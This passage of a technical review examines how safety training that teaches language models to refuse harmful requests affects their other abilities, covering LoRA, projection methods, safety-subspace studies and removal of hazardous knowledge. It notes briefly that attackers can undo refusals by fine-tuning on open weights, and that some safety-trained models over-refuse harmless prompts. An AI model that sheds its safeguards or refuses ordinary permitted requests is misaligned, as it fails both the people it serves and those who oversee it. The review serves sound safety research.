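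Another safeguard is a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point during training. InstructGPT's training also used one. Niu and colleagues tested the penalty with GRPO, an RL method that scores each reply relative to other replies to the same prompt. The model became much safer without the penalty but lost a lot of general ability. Adding the penalty preserved that ability but made the safety gain much smaller.

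This happens because KL divergence counts both wanted and unwanted changes, so the penalty resists the shift towards refusing. The training prompts are also all about safety, so the penalty directly limits changes to the model's replies on topics such as burglary, but only indirectly limits changes to unrelated skills such as algebra. The experiment only compared one penalty with none, and a weaker one might have struck a better balance.

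Weight averaging takes place after training. The developer blends the old and new weights:

$$W_{\text{blend}} = (1-\lambda)\,W_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,W_{\text{after}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, each weight ends up halfway between its two values. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that this gave the best balance between alignment and forgetting among the methods compared, though the training in those experiments used rewards for general human preferences rather than refusals. Averaging undoes part of everything the training did, including what the developer wanted. In the refusal experiment by Sun and colleagues, it removed almost two thirds of the loss on IFEval but also more than half of the gain on StrongReject.

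### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the form of an update. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix $W$ independently. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling setting, and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 1 adjusts 8,192. A rank-1 update measures how strongly the input matches one pattern and adds one fixed output in proportion to that match. If refusing is a thin decision, a rank-1 update may be enough, because the pattern could detect harmful requests and the output could push the model towards declining.

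Xue and Mirzasoleiman took three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and trained them on harmful questions paired with refusals. Training all the weights made the models safer but worse at mathematics, science and programming. LoRA with rank 1 made them about as safe and kept their reasoning performance close to its original level, with slight drops in a few cases and gains in others. In the 14-billion-parameter model, higher ranks brought no clear benefit, and the middle layers mattered most. The safety tests used direct harmful questions, not jailbreaks.

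They also offer a theory of when LoRA should work. In a simplified model where both the ability and the safety task are linear maps, the damage to the ability is at most about

$$C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{safe}}}{D}$$

where $C$ is the error of a model that has lost the ability entirely, and $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the rank that the safety task needs. The formula applies when $r$ is at least that large. $D$ is the intrinsic dimension of the ability, roughly the number of directions over which it is spread. Suppose the chosen rank is one too high. If $D$ is 118.5, the damage is under 1% of $C$. If $D$ is 1.2, it could reach 83%. Complex abilities should therefore survive better than simple ones.

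The theory does explain how full training can erase an ability unrelated to safety. The safety data contain faint noise along the directions that the ability uses. Full training suppresses that noise by setting the weights there to zero, which also erases the ability. But the proof assumes that the safety task and the ability use perpendicular directions, which is close to assuming what the thin-decision view needs to show.

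LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried it on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small ordinary assistant. Their intuition, which they did not measure, is that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning, with a lower intrinsic dimension.

Mou and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They excluded reasoning models and got good results with LoRA on ordinary assistants with at least 7 billion parameters. Their safety data had about 4,000 harmful requests written as jailbreaks, each with a safe reply, and their mixed data added 12,000 general examples. The table shows their SFT results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The jailbreak column gives the percentage of unsafe replies on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic jailbreak prompts. MATH-500 is a mathematics test, and MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10.

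| Training | Jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.05 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 7.65 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 6.64 |
| All weights, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 6.80 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 7.64 |

LoRA did better than mixing in every column. Training all of Llama 3.1 8B's weights on safety data alone lowered its MMLU score from 54.5 to 9.3, while LoRA left it at 53.5. A score of 9.3 is far below the 25 expected from guessing on four-option questions. Mou and colleagues saw that models with all their weights trained this way often refused harmless instructions, so much of the drop probably reflected changed behaviour rather than lost knowledge. LoRA still lowered some scores, with Mistral-7B losing 3.5 points on MMLU and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model losing 3.8 on MATH-500.

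To explain these results, Mou and colleagues compared the main input directions of each update with those of the original weights. On a similarity scale where 0 means perpendicular, LoRA updates typically scored below 0.1 and full updates above 0.4. LoRA also disturbed the model's internal states less on harmless requests, even though it changed the weights more in most layers. LoRA updates for finance and programming overlapped more with the original weights than the safety update did, and they did more damage.

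The low scores are weaker evidence than they look. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical similarity of about 1/64, or 0.016, so a score below 0.1 may just mean the update didn't line up with the model's dominant directions. The comparison also covered only the top eight directions of each matrix. An update can avoid all eight and still affect an ability that relies on the others.

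Sun and colleagues' results also show that LoRA alone is not enough. In their test, LoRA gave the highest StrongReject score and the lowest IFEval score of all the methods. When they followed SFT with DPO, both using LoRA, StrongReject reached 100, but MMLU fell to 64.8 and IFEval to 29.4. Their LoRA learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was ten times that of Mou and colleagues. This may account for much of the difference in results, although the data and tests differed too. A low rank limits how many directions an update can use, but not which ones or how far it moves along them.

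### Projection onto what ordinary inputs don't use

Projection chooses the directions deliberately, using a sample of the abilities that the developer wants to keep. Niu and colleagues start from a single weight matrix $W$. They run ordinary tasks through the model and store the inputs that reach $W$ as the columns of a matrix $K$. The outputs are $V = WK$. If safety training adds an update $\Delta$, the new outputs are

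$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = V + \Delta K$$

So if $\Delta K = 0$, the outputs for the stored inputs stay exactly the same, however large the update is. Niu and colleagues say that such updates lie in the null space of $K$. If the condition holds for every matrix that training changes, each layer passes the same values to the next, so the model's predictions on the stored text also stay the same.

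For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers, and every stored input has a zero in second place, like (3, 0) or (7, 0). Take the update

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The change adds nothing to the outputs for the stored inputs, because it multiplies their first number by zero and their second number is already zero. A burglary request represented as (3, 1) gets a shift of (5, −2), which could push the model towards refusing. But a question about killing a Python process might be represented as (3, 0.5) and get half that shift. The condition protects that question only if the developer stored inputs like it.

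$K$ can have far more columns than rows, so Niu and colleagues work with the smaller square matrix $KK^\top$, which has the same null space. They find the directions that the stored inputs hardly use and collect them as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$. Before each step, they multiply the safety gradient by $\hat U \hat U^\top$, which removes everything outside those directions. Real inputs use nearly every direction at least a little, so the method needs a cut-off for what counts as unused, and $\Delta K$ is only close to zero. They also show that a small enough projected step does not make the safety objective worse. This result doesn't establish how much safety improves, and if the stored inputs used every direction, the projected step would be zero.

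Niu and colleagues' full method, null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO), combines this projection with GRPO and drops the KL penalty. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 11,000 safety examples, with a safety classifier as the grader. They built $K$ from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code.

Qwen's rate of harmful replies fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe instruction. Its general abilities barely changed. MMLU stayed at 71.7, the school mathematics test GSM8K went from 81.7 to 82.0, and a programming test stayed at 24.1. Llama also became safer and kept most of its scores, but its win rate fell from 96.2% to 93.2% on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older model. DPO on safety preferences lowered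 Llama's GSM8K score from 75.4 to 62.6, while NSPO left it at 76.4.

The choice of examples for $K$ made surprisingly little difference. Qwen scored 83.2 on GSM8K with only code in $K$ and 82.9 with only mathematics. This may be because inputs from different tasks use mostly the same directions, so a sample from one task protects the others. If so, that would help the method, since no developer can sample every ability.

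*AlphaSteer* (2025) applies the same condition to activations instead of weights. While the model is running, the method adds a correction that is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. The weights don't change, so neither does the knowledge stored in them. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a competing method, later found that AlphaSteer gave a worse trade-off on all three models tested, especially Qwen2.5-7B. The condition is exact in theory, but how well a system meets it depends on estimates from a limited sample.

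### Projection of the safety gradient

Sun and colleagues use gradients instead of stored inputs. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), starts from the approximation that a safety step changes the loss on another task by $-\eta \langle g_{\text{ref}}, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$. To keep that loss steady, the step has to be perpendicular to $g_{\text{ref}}$. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 along $g_{\text{ref}}$. OGPSA subtracts the part of the safety gradient that lies along it:

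$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - \langle g_{\text{safe}}, u \rangle \, u$$

Suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the reference direction is (1, 0). The calculation goes as follows:

- The overlap is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3.
- Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), and the model moves by $-\eta$ times this.
- The reference loss changes by $-\eta$ × (1 × 0 + 0 × 4) = 0.
- The safety loss changes by $-\eta$ × (3 × 0 + 4 × 4) = −16$\eta$. The original step would have changed it by −25$\eta$.

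To first order, the projected step therefore keeps 16/25, or 64%, of the safety gain and leaves the reference loss unchanged. No other step of the same length that leaves the reference loss unchanged lowers the safety loss faster. The first component of any such step is zero, so only the second component of the safety gradient, 4, affects the result, and the safety loss falls fastest when the step moves directly against it.

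Projection also removes overlap that would have lowered the reference loss. The projected step is (0, 4) whether the reference gradient is (−1, 0) or (1, 0). With (−1, 0), the original step would raise the reference loss by 3$\eta$, and projection prevents that increase. With (1, 0), the original step would lower the loss by 3$\eta$, so projection prevents an improvement.

In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues use two reference directions, one from 200 examples of helpful answers and one from 200 examples that test truthfulness. They remove any overlap between the two so that OGPSA doesn't subtract the same component twice. During SFT, they recalculate both directions every 30 steps.

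On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the StrongReject score rose from 44.8 to 87.4, 93% of the gain from plain SFT. The loss on MMLU shrank from 1.5 points to 0.3 and the loss on IFEval from 7.0 to 1.3, and the SimpleQA score also recovered. Training took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT and 4 hours 5 minutes for mixing in general data. An automated jailbreak search succeeded against the projected model 26% of the time instead of 32%.

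On Llama 3.1 8B, projection recovered most of the loss on MMLU but less than a third of the loss on IFEval. Plain SFT lowered the IFEval score from 67.3 to 57.1, and SFT with projection lowered it to 60.3. On Qwen, when DPO followed SFT, projection raised IFEval from 51.9 to 64.0 but lowered MMLU from 72.1 to 70.6.

### What projection leaves unprotected

OGPSA protects the abilities in its reference sample, and others only by chance. On AdvGLUE, which tests whether a model still understands text altered to confuse it, Qwen's score fell from 77.6 to 69.5 after plain SFT, and projection raised it only to 69.7. Mixing in general data did much better, at 75.4. It is also hard to predict which abilities a given sample will protect. IFEval tests instruction following, yet the score was higher with only the truthfulness examples as a reference (62.9) than with only the helpfulness examples (58.0,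 close to plain SFT).

Even within the sample, each reference direction protects only the average training loss. That average over 200 examples can stay the same while the model gets worse at some and better at others, just as an unchanged test score can hide forgetting. NSPO is stricter because it aims to preserve the output for every stored input.

OGPSA's guarantee also holds only for small steps from the current weights, and the reference gradients change as the weights move. When Sun and colleagues calculated the reference directions once and never updated them, the IFEval score was 58.0 instead of 63.0, so most of the protection was lost. The constraint $\Delta K = 0$ holds for steps of any size, but only for the stored inputs.

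Neither study shows that the new refusals are limited to harmful requests. Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Niu and colleagues report no refusal rates for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These are also the requests that a projection built from mathematics and code is least likely to cover.

The starting models had also already learned to refuse. Before NSPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave harmful replies to only 1.4% of the requests in AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts. Before OGPSA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fully or partly refused 65.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The experiments therefore measure only the ability lost when existing refusals are strengthened, and leave out any ability the model lost when it first learned to refuse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman started with reasoning models that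 had low safety scores and so were closer to a helpful-only model, but they tested LoRA rather than projection.

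## The view that safety and ability cannot be cleanly separated

To help someone locked out of their own house but refuse to explain how to get through a neighbour's front door, a model has to work out whose house it is, whether the owner has agreed and what the person probably intends. Both requests are about opening a locked door, so a list of dangerous words wouldn't distinguish them. Some researchers conclude that safety relies on the same parts of the network as ordinary comprehension, and that an update that changes safety will therefore tend to change other abilities too.

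Li, Su and colleagues (2026) reason in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that a model has to identify the harmful meaning of a request before it can refuse, and that identifying meaning is a general ability. This shows that refusals use general understanding, but not that safety training has to change it. If a model already understands burglary well enough, training only has to link that understanding to a refusal. The argument is stronger for requests the model misjudges, such as a jailbreak with a disguised purpose or an ambiguous chemistry question. To judge these better, the model has to understand them better, and it uses the same understanding to help chemistry students.

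### Looking for the parts that carry safety

Li and colleagues tested four published methods for finding a "safety region", a set of weights, neurons or layers that is supposedly responsible for a model's safety. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests, then divided the number of components that appeared in all ten results by the number that appeared in at least one. A perfectly stable region would score 1. Three methods mostly scored between 0.28 and 0.72, and Li and colleagues could not reproduce the fourth. When they excluded components that also mattered for ordinary requests, the score for a neuron-based method in Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 0.58 to 0.19.

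The original scores are well above chance, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common. The methods therefore find something stable, but much of it also handles ordinary requests, as expected if harmful requests first pass through the parts of the model that read any request. The weights left after excluding this shared part vary with the choice of examples, either because no separate safety region exists or because the methods are too crude to find it.

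*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early version of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, found a more specific conflict. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 2 7B to be harmless and another to be helpful, and many of the same neurons mattered for both. When they gave about 15,000 shared neurons in the harmless copy the values from the helpful one, its helpfulness score rose by 9.3 and its harm score by 9.7. The opposite swap lowered harm by 12.9 and helpfulness by 3.5. The two goals apparently require different values in these neurons, which would explain some of the alignment tax. But the helpfulness score reflects an automatic grader's preferences, and the neurons that mattered for reasoning overlapped much less with the safety neurons.

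### How to build a "safety subspace"

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether a limited set of directions in a model's weights is responsible for safety and nothing else. They used Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters). Their practical concern was keeping a model safe through later fine-tuning, so their results bear only indirectly on keeping abilities intact during safety training.

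They built the subspace from the change that alignment had made to the weights:

$$\Delta_A = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits each matrix of this change into directions and ranks them by how much of the change they account for. Ponkshe and colleagues kept the top $k$ directions as the columns of a matrix $U_k$. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on a new task, which produced an update $\Delta_T$, and split that update in two:

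$$\Delta_T = \underbrace{U_k U_k^\top \Delta_T}_{\text{onto the subspace}} + \underbrace{(I - U_k U_k^\top)\,\Delta_T}_{\text{away from it}}$$

If the subspace contains only the direction (1, 0) and the update is (2, 1), the part of the update inside the subspace is (2, 0). This part has 4/5 of the update's squared length, which Ponkshe and colleagues call its energy.

The new tasks included a useful one, made up of 20,000 mathematics problems, and a harmful one, made up of 4,000 dangerous requests with answers that complied. Ponkshe and colleagues measured accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and had GPT-4o-mini rate replies to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. They also ran two controls with the same number of directions, one using directions picked at random from $\Delta_A$ and the other using the top directions of a random matrix.

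### What the projections did

Useful and harmful updates put about the same share of their energy into the alignment directions, and the share was also about the same for both controls. It grew steadily with the number of directions. If alignment directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have put an unusually large share of its energy into them.

The effects on behaviour did differ. The table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of an update that lies in a quarter of the possible directions. "Top" means the top alignment directions, and "random" means random directions from $\Delta_A$. Each range runs from the aligned model's score to the score of the model with the full update. GSM8K scores come from the useful training and harm scores from the harmful training.

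| Model | GSM8K range (%) | Top | Random | Harm range | Top | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 to 36 | 21 | 16 | 2.80 to 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 to 61 | 53 | 50 | 1.55 to 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 to 72 | 64 | 63 | 1.47 to 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 to 81 | 74 | 75 | 1.30 to 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 to 30 | 24 | 23 | 1.74 to 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

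Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions are powerful in general, because they amplify both useful and harmful training. The results for Qwen2.5 1.5B fit this conclusion well, since the top directions produced 43% of the full gain in mathematics and 46% of the full rise in harm, while random directions produced about 20% of each.

This view fits the larger models less well. In Llama 2 7B, the top directions produced 36% of the rise in harm and random ones only 10%, while the figures for mathematics were 40% and 30%. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so a gap of one point could easily be due to chance. The three larger models therefore show a clear effect on harm but not on mathematics, so the alignment directions may be partly specific to safety.

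Ponkshe and colleagues next tried to remove harm from a mixed update. They trained on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, which raised Qwen2.5 3B's GSM8K score from 61% to 73% and its harm score from 1.47 to 1.99. As they projected away more of the alignment directions, both scores fell. The mathematics score fell faster than when they removed random directions, while the harm score fell at about the same rate. Removing the supposed safety subspace was therefore a worse way to filter out harm than removing a random one.

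One problem is that $\Delta_A$ contains much more than safety. It covers everything that turned a base model into an assistant, which for Qwen2.5 1.5B also raised its GSM8K score from 21% to 47%. Directions that helped a model learn mathematics once would probably help again. Ponkshe and colleagues addressed this by training base models only on safe replies and building a second subspace from that change. But the training worked poorly, lowering Llama 2 7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned version scored 1.74. They also report the same pattern after safety training with DPO, and they found no single layer that separated safety from general learning.

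*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, 2026) reports a method that protects a safety-sensitive subspace while Llama 2 7B Chat learns mathematics. It cut the average harmful score from 14.4% with an earlier defence to 3.6%, and raised GSM8K accuracy from 26% to 28%. Some subspaces therefore seem useful, even if the ones Ponkshe and colleagues built are not.

### The overlap and activation tests

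A safety subspace might still exist somewhere outside the top alignment directions. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of whole updates. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold the main directions of two updates, $k_V$ and $k_W$ in number, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_V^\top Q_W$. The result is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the larger. Random sets score $\max(k_V, k_W)/d$ on average, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, so two random sets of 1,024 directions in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.25.

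Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so if a safety subspace existed, their updates should overlap strongly. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model. For the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. Both came from training that started from the same weights and used the same settings, which may explain some of their similarity. But that doesn't explain why, in the models trained only on safe replies, the safety update was closer to the mathematics update than to the harmful one.

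The test can show that two updates are broadly similar, but it is poorly suited to finding a small refusal mechanism. If two updates each have 400 main directions and share exactly one, the shared direction adds only 1/400 to the score.

The activation test has a similar weakness, because two groups of activations can vary along the same directions and still be easy to tell apart. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through their models and recorded the activations at the last token generated. The activations for harmful and mathematics prompts shared many of their main directions, sometimes more than the two harmful sets shared with each other. But two long, parallel clouds of points with a narrow gap between them also have the same main direction, and a straight line separates them perfectly. This is how Ponkshe and colleagues can find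 heavy overlap while Hu and colleagues' simple classifiers distinguish safe from unsafe answers almost perfectly.

Whether safety can be separated from ability may also depend on model size. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) used positive and negative emotion as a stand-in for an abstract concept like safety. The two formed separate clusters in models with more than 3,000 activation dimensions but were heavily mixed in smaller ones. Three of the five models in the subspace study have about 2,000 dimensions or fewer.

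### Why a projection may stop working

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to doubt projection methods in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They ask why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can damage a model's safety even when the first updates seem unrelated to safety.

Near the aligned model, they approximate the loss of safety from a change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights as

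$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sharply the model's outputs respond to movement in each direction. Their argument needs three conditions:

- Safety is sensitive to only a few directions, where the curvature is sharp.
- The new task's gradient is initially almost perpendicular to those directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss bends the path of training towards them.

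A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how this works. Safety depends only on $y$. Both weights start at zero, and the new task's loss is $-x - 0.1xy$. At the start, changing $y$ doesn't affect this loss, so training moves only $x$, and a projection that removes movement along $y$ has no effect. But once $x$ is positive, raising $y$ also lowers the loss. After training for a short time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $0.05t^2$. If the drop in safety is $50y^2$, it is about $0.125t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies the drop by about 16.

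Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under their conditions, the loss of safety early in training grows at least in proportion to $\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$, where $\lambda$ is the sharpness of the sensitive directions and $\gamma$ is the strength of the bending. The damage they call structurally inevitable is so only if all three conditions hold, and a task with $\gamma = 0$ would avoid it. The main proof also assumes that the starting model meets its safety goals perfectly, although they say weaker assumptions are enough.

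The theory concerns keeping safety during later training, so applying it to keeping ability during safety training is an inference. The mathematics also permits this reverse case, in which the protected skill could be algebra and the new task refusing, but it is less clear whether the theory's conditions hold there. Springer and colleagues describe safety as unusually brittle compared with general abilities, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory suggests that complex abilities are spread over many directions. Such an ability may have no small set of sharp directions for training to drift into.

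Recalculating the protected directions during training, as Sun and colleagues do, partly addresses this problem. In the example with two weights, it would catch the push on $y$ as soon as $x$ had moved, provided the method had identified $y$ as important. A method that relies on gradients may fail to do so, because if the protected loss is already at its minimum, its gradient is zero and shows no direction to avoid, however sharp the curvature. Measuring curvature directly could help. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, 2026) reports that a method of this kind reduced harmful replies while maintaining or improving utility.

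*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) offers an alternative to the curvature explanation. It proposes that later training pulls a model back along a persistent direction set by large changes early in its training. On this account, the model's history matters more than how each new task's path bends.

### Evidence that refusal is concentrated

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, moved weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They compared attention weights, which move information between tokens, with MLP weights, which process each token separately. Their larger test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained RealSafe-R1-7B refused and its unaligned counterpart answered. Moving all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, compared with 8 for all the attention weights.

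Part of this gap may be due to size, because a model with this architecture has about seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights. The results by depth are easier to compare. Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into four-layer blocks and added them one at a time, each time choosing the block that increased refusals most. They chose layers 8–11 first in all six searches, which covered two model pairs and three prompt sets.

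Although the effect is concentrated in these layers, they are not enough on their own. They produced only 13 refusals out of 100, and never more than 2 out of 30 in the Llama pair. The blocks also interacted, since six of RealSafe's seven blocks produced 64 refusals but all seven produced 61. Moving the full set of MLP weights also led the model to refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, so the same weights carried both wanted and unwanted refusals. Zong and colleagues did not test whether moving these weights reduced general abilities.

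This adds to the evidence that a few internal directions can control refusals. Similarly, *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different refusal examples push the weights in almost the same direction during training.

### A local decision that uses shared understanding

Both sets of findings can be true. Much of the network may help work out that a user wants to enter a neighbour's house, and a small part may then turn that judgement into a refusal. Safety training could change that small part and leave the rest nearly unchanged.

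Several studies support this division between recognizing harm and refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that training models to accept harmful requests hardly changed their internal judgement of whether the requests were harmful. In the multilingual model examined in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), information about harm appears in the middle layers and is largely shared across languages. The change that produces a refusal comes later and is nearly perpendicular to that information.

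Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked moral representations and refusal through the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints. The directions that represent moral content formed during pretraining. Instruction training then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not change them. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a similarity of 0.155 to its closest precursor in the base model, where 1 means identical. In a causal test on 42 pairs of requests, refusals depended on a narrow signal of harm, and about three quarters of what drove them lay outside the moral directions.

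The division is cleaner in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusals in Llama draw on broader moral content. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that in the late layers, where safety signals are strongest, harm detection is closely tied to the prompt's language in Llama and Qwen but not in Gemma. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*. They treat the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing the underlying representations as a hypothesis about particular models, not a settled explanation.

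### An experiment that could separate the two readings

Under both readings, damaging a model's general understanding would make its refusals worse, so testing for that effect would do little to distinguish them. A better experiment would compare how much different updates reduce ability for the same gain in safety.

A researcher could start with a helpful-only model, so that the training has to create refusals, and make three copies. The researcher would train all the weights in the first copy, only a small region linked to refusal in the second, such as the MLP weights in layers 8–11, and a random region of the same size in the third. All three would be trained on the same harmful requests and harmless lookalikes until they refused the same share of new harmful requests, including disguised ones. The researcher would then test their general abilities and answers to new lookalikes. The random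 region serves as a control because a small update may do less damage simply by being small.

By Li and colleagues' criteria, changing a real safety region should change safety but leave other abilities alone, and different kinds of harmful request should lead to the same region. If refusal is a local decision, changing the refusal region should reach the target with less loss of ability than either alternative. If safety and ability are inseparable, changing that region should either miss the target or lose about as much ability as full training.

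Whether safety can be separated from ability may depend on how hard the requests are to recognise. Changing a small region of the model might be enough to make it refuse a blunt question about burglary, because it can already recognise one. That might not be enough if the question is disguised and the model has yet to learn to recognise it.

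## The view that dangerous knowledge should be removed as well

A model that refuses to describe how to make a nerve agent may still have the description in its weights. An occasional failure to refuse does limited harm on most subjects, but some researchers argue that a single failure could be catastrophic when the subject is biological, chemical or similar weapons. They want developers to delete such knowledge or never teach it. On this view, training that changes refusals and leaves all knowledge alone has the wrong aim, even if it turns out to be possible.

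### The argument from public weights

The argument for removing dangerous knowledge is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. Someone who has the weights can run the model without screening and retrain it until it stops refusing, and the developer can't recall the copies. A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests, watch for misuse and fix weaknesses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. EleutherAI's shorter account of the same research, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, concludes that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only where users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

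Deletion would leave such an attacker with little to gain. It can also protect private models if their refusals fail, though the need is less clear there because some leading models now withstand determined attacks. But O'Brien and colleagues put the most capable public models only six to twelve months behind the private ones, so knowledge that a company guards today may soon be available in public weights.

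### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Deletion is worth little if an attacker can quickly teach the knowledge again. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much text that takes. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, because even small models know enough medicine to measure, and biology as the neighbouring subject that should survive. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters from scratch as follows:

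- A classifier ranked the documents in a large web corpus by medical content. Glarou and Jaggi removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the text.
- They trained the model on the rest in the usual way.
- After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step on the most medical of the removed documents, in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting them.

They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the full corpus. The table shows the results for the largest models. The first three columns give the rise in task loss relative to the model trained on the full corpus. Task loss is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the correct answers to test questions, so a larger rise means less knowledge. Token filtering removes medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. RMU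 is an unlearning method that Glarou and Jaggi applied to the filtered model after pretraining.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

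Suppression was the hardest to undo and the most precise. Its effect on medicine was about seven times its effect on biology, compared with about four times for RMU and three for either kind of filtering. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the ratio for suppression was about four, so precision seems to improve with model size.

One of their side experiments shows why a test on a neighbouring subject is necessary, since loss on general text can miss damage there. Training software tracks running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for the ordinary steps and the suppression steps. When the two kinds of step shared averages in the smallest model, loss on general text hardly changed, but loss on biology papers rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when the averages were separate.

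These results come from small models and a stand-in subject, and the attacker always succeeded eventually. Two million tokens is roughly the text of a few hundred research papers. Relearning took 20 times as much training after suppression as after filtering alone, but filtering alone had left very little training to do.

### Unlearning by scrambling activations

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both an unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), and the standard test of hazardous knowledge, WMDP. Experts wrote the test's four-option questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for knowledge too dangerous to publish. They held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which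 suggests that the proxy is reasonable.

RMU works on the activations at one layer of the model. It needs two collections of text, one hazardous and one ordinary, and a frozen copy of the original model. Before training starts, the developer picks a random direction $u$ of length 1 and a large number $c$. Let $a_{\text{old}}$ be the activations of the frozen copy and $a_{\text{new}}$ those of the model in training. As *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* sets out, the loss has two terms:

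$$\underbrace{\lVert a_{\text{new}} - c\,u \rVert^2}_{\text{on hazardous text}} \qquad \underbrace{\lVert a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}_{\text{on ordinary text}}$$

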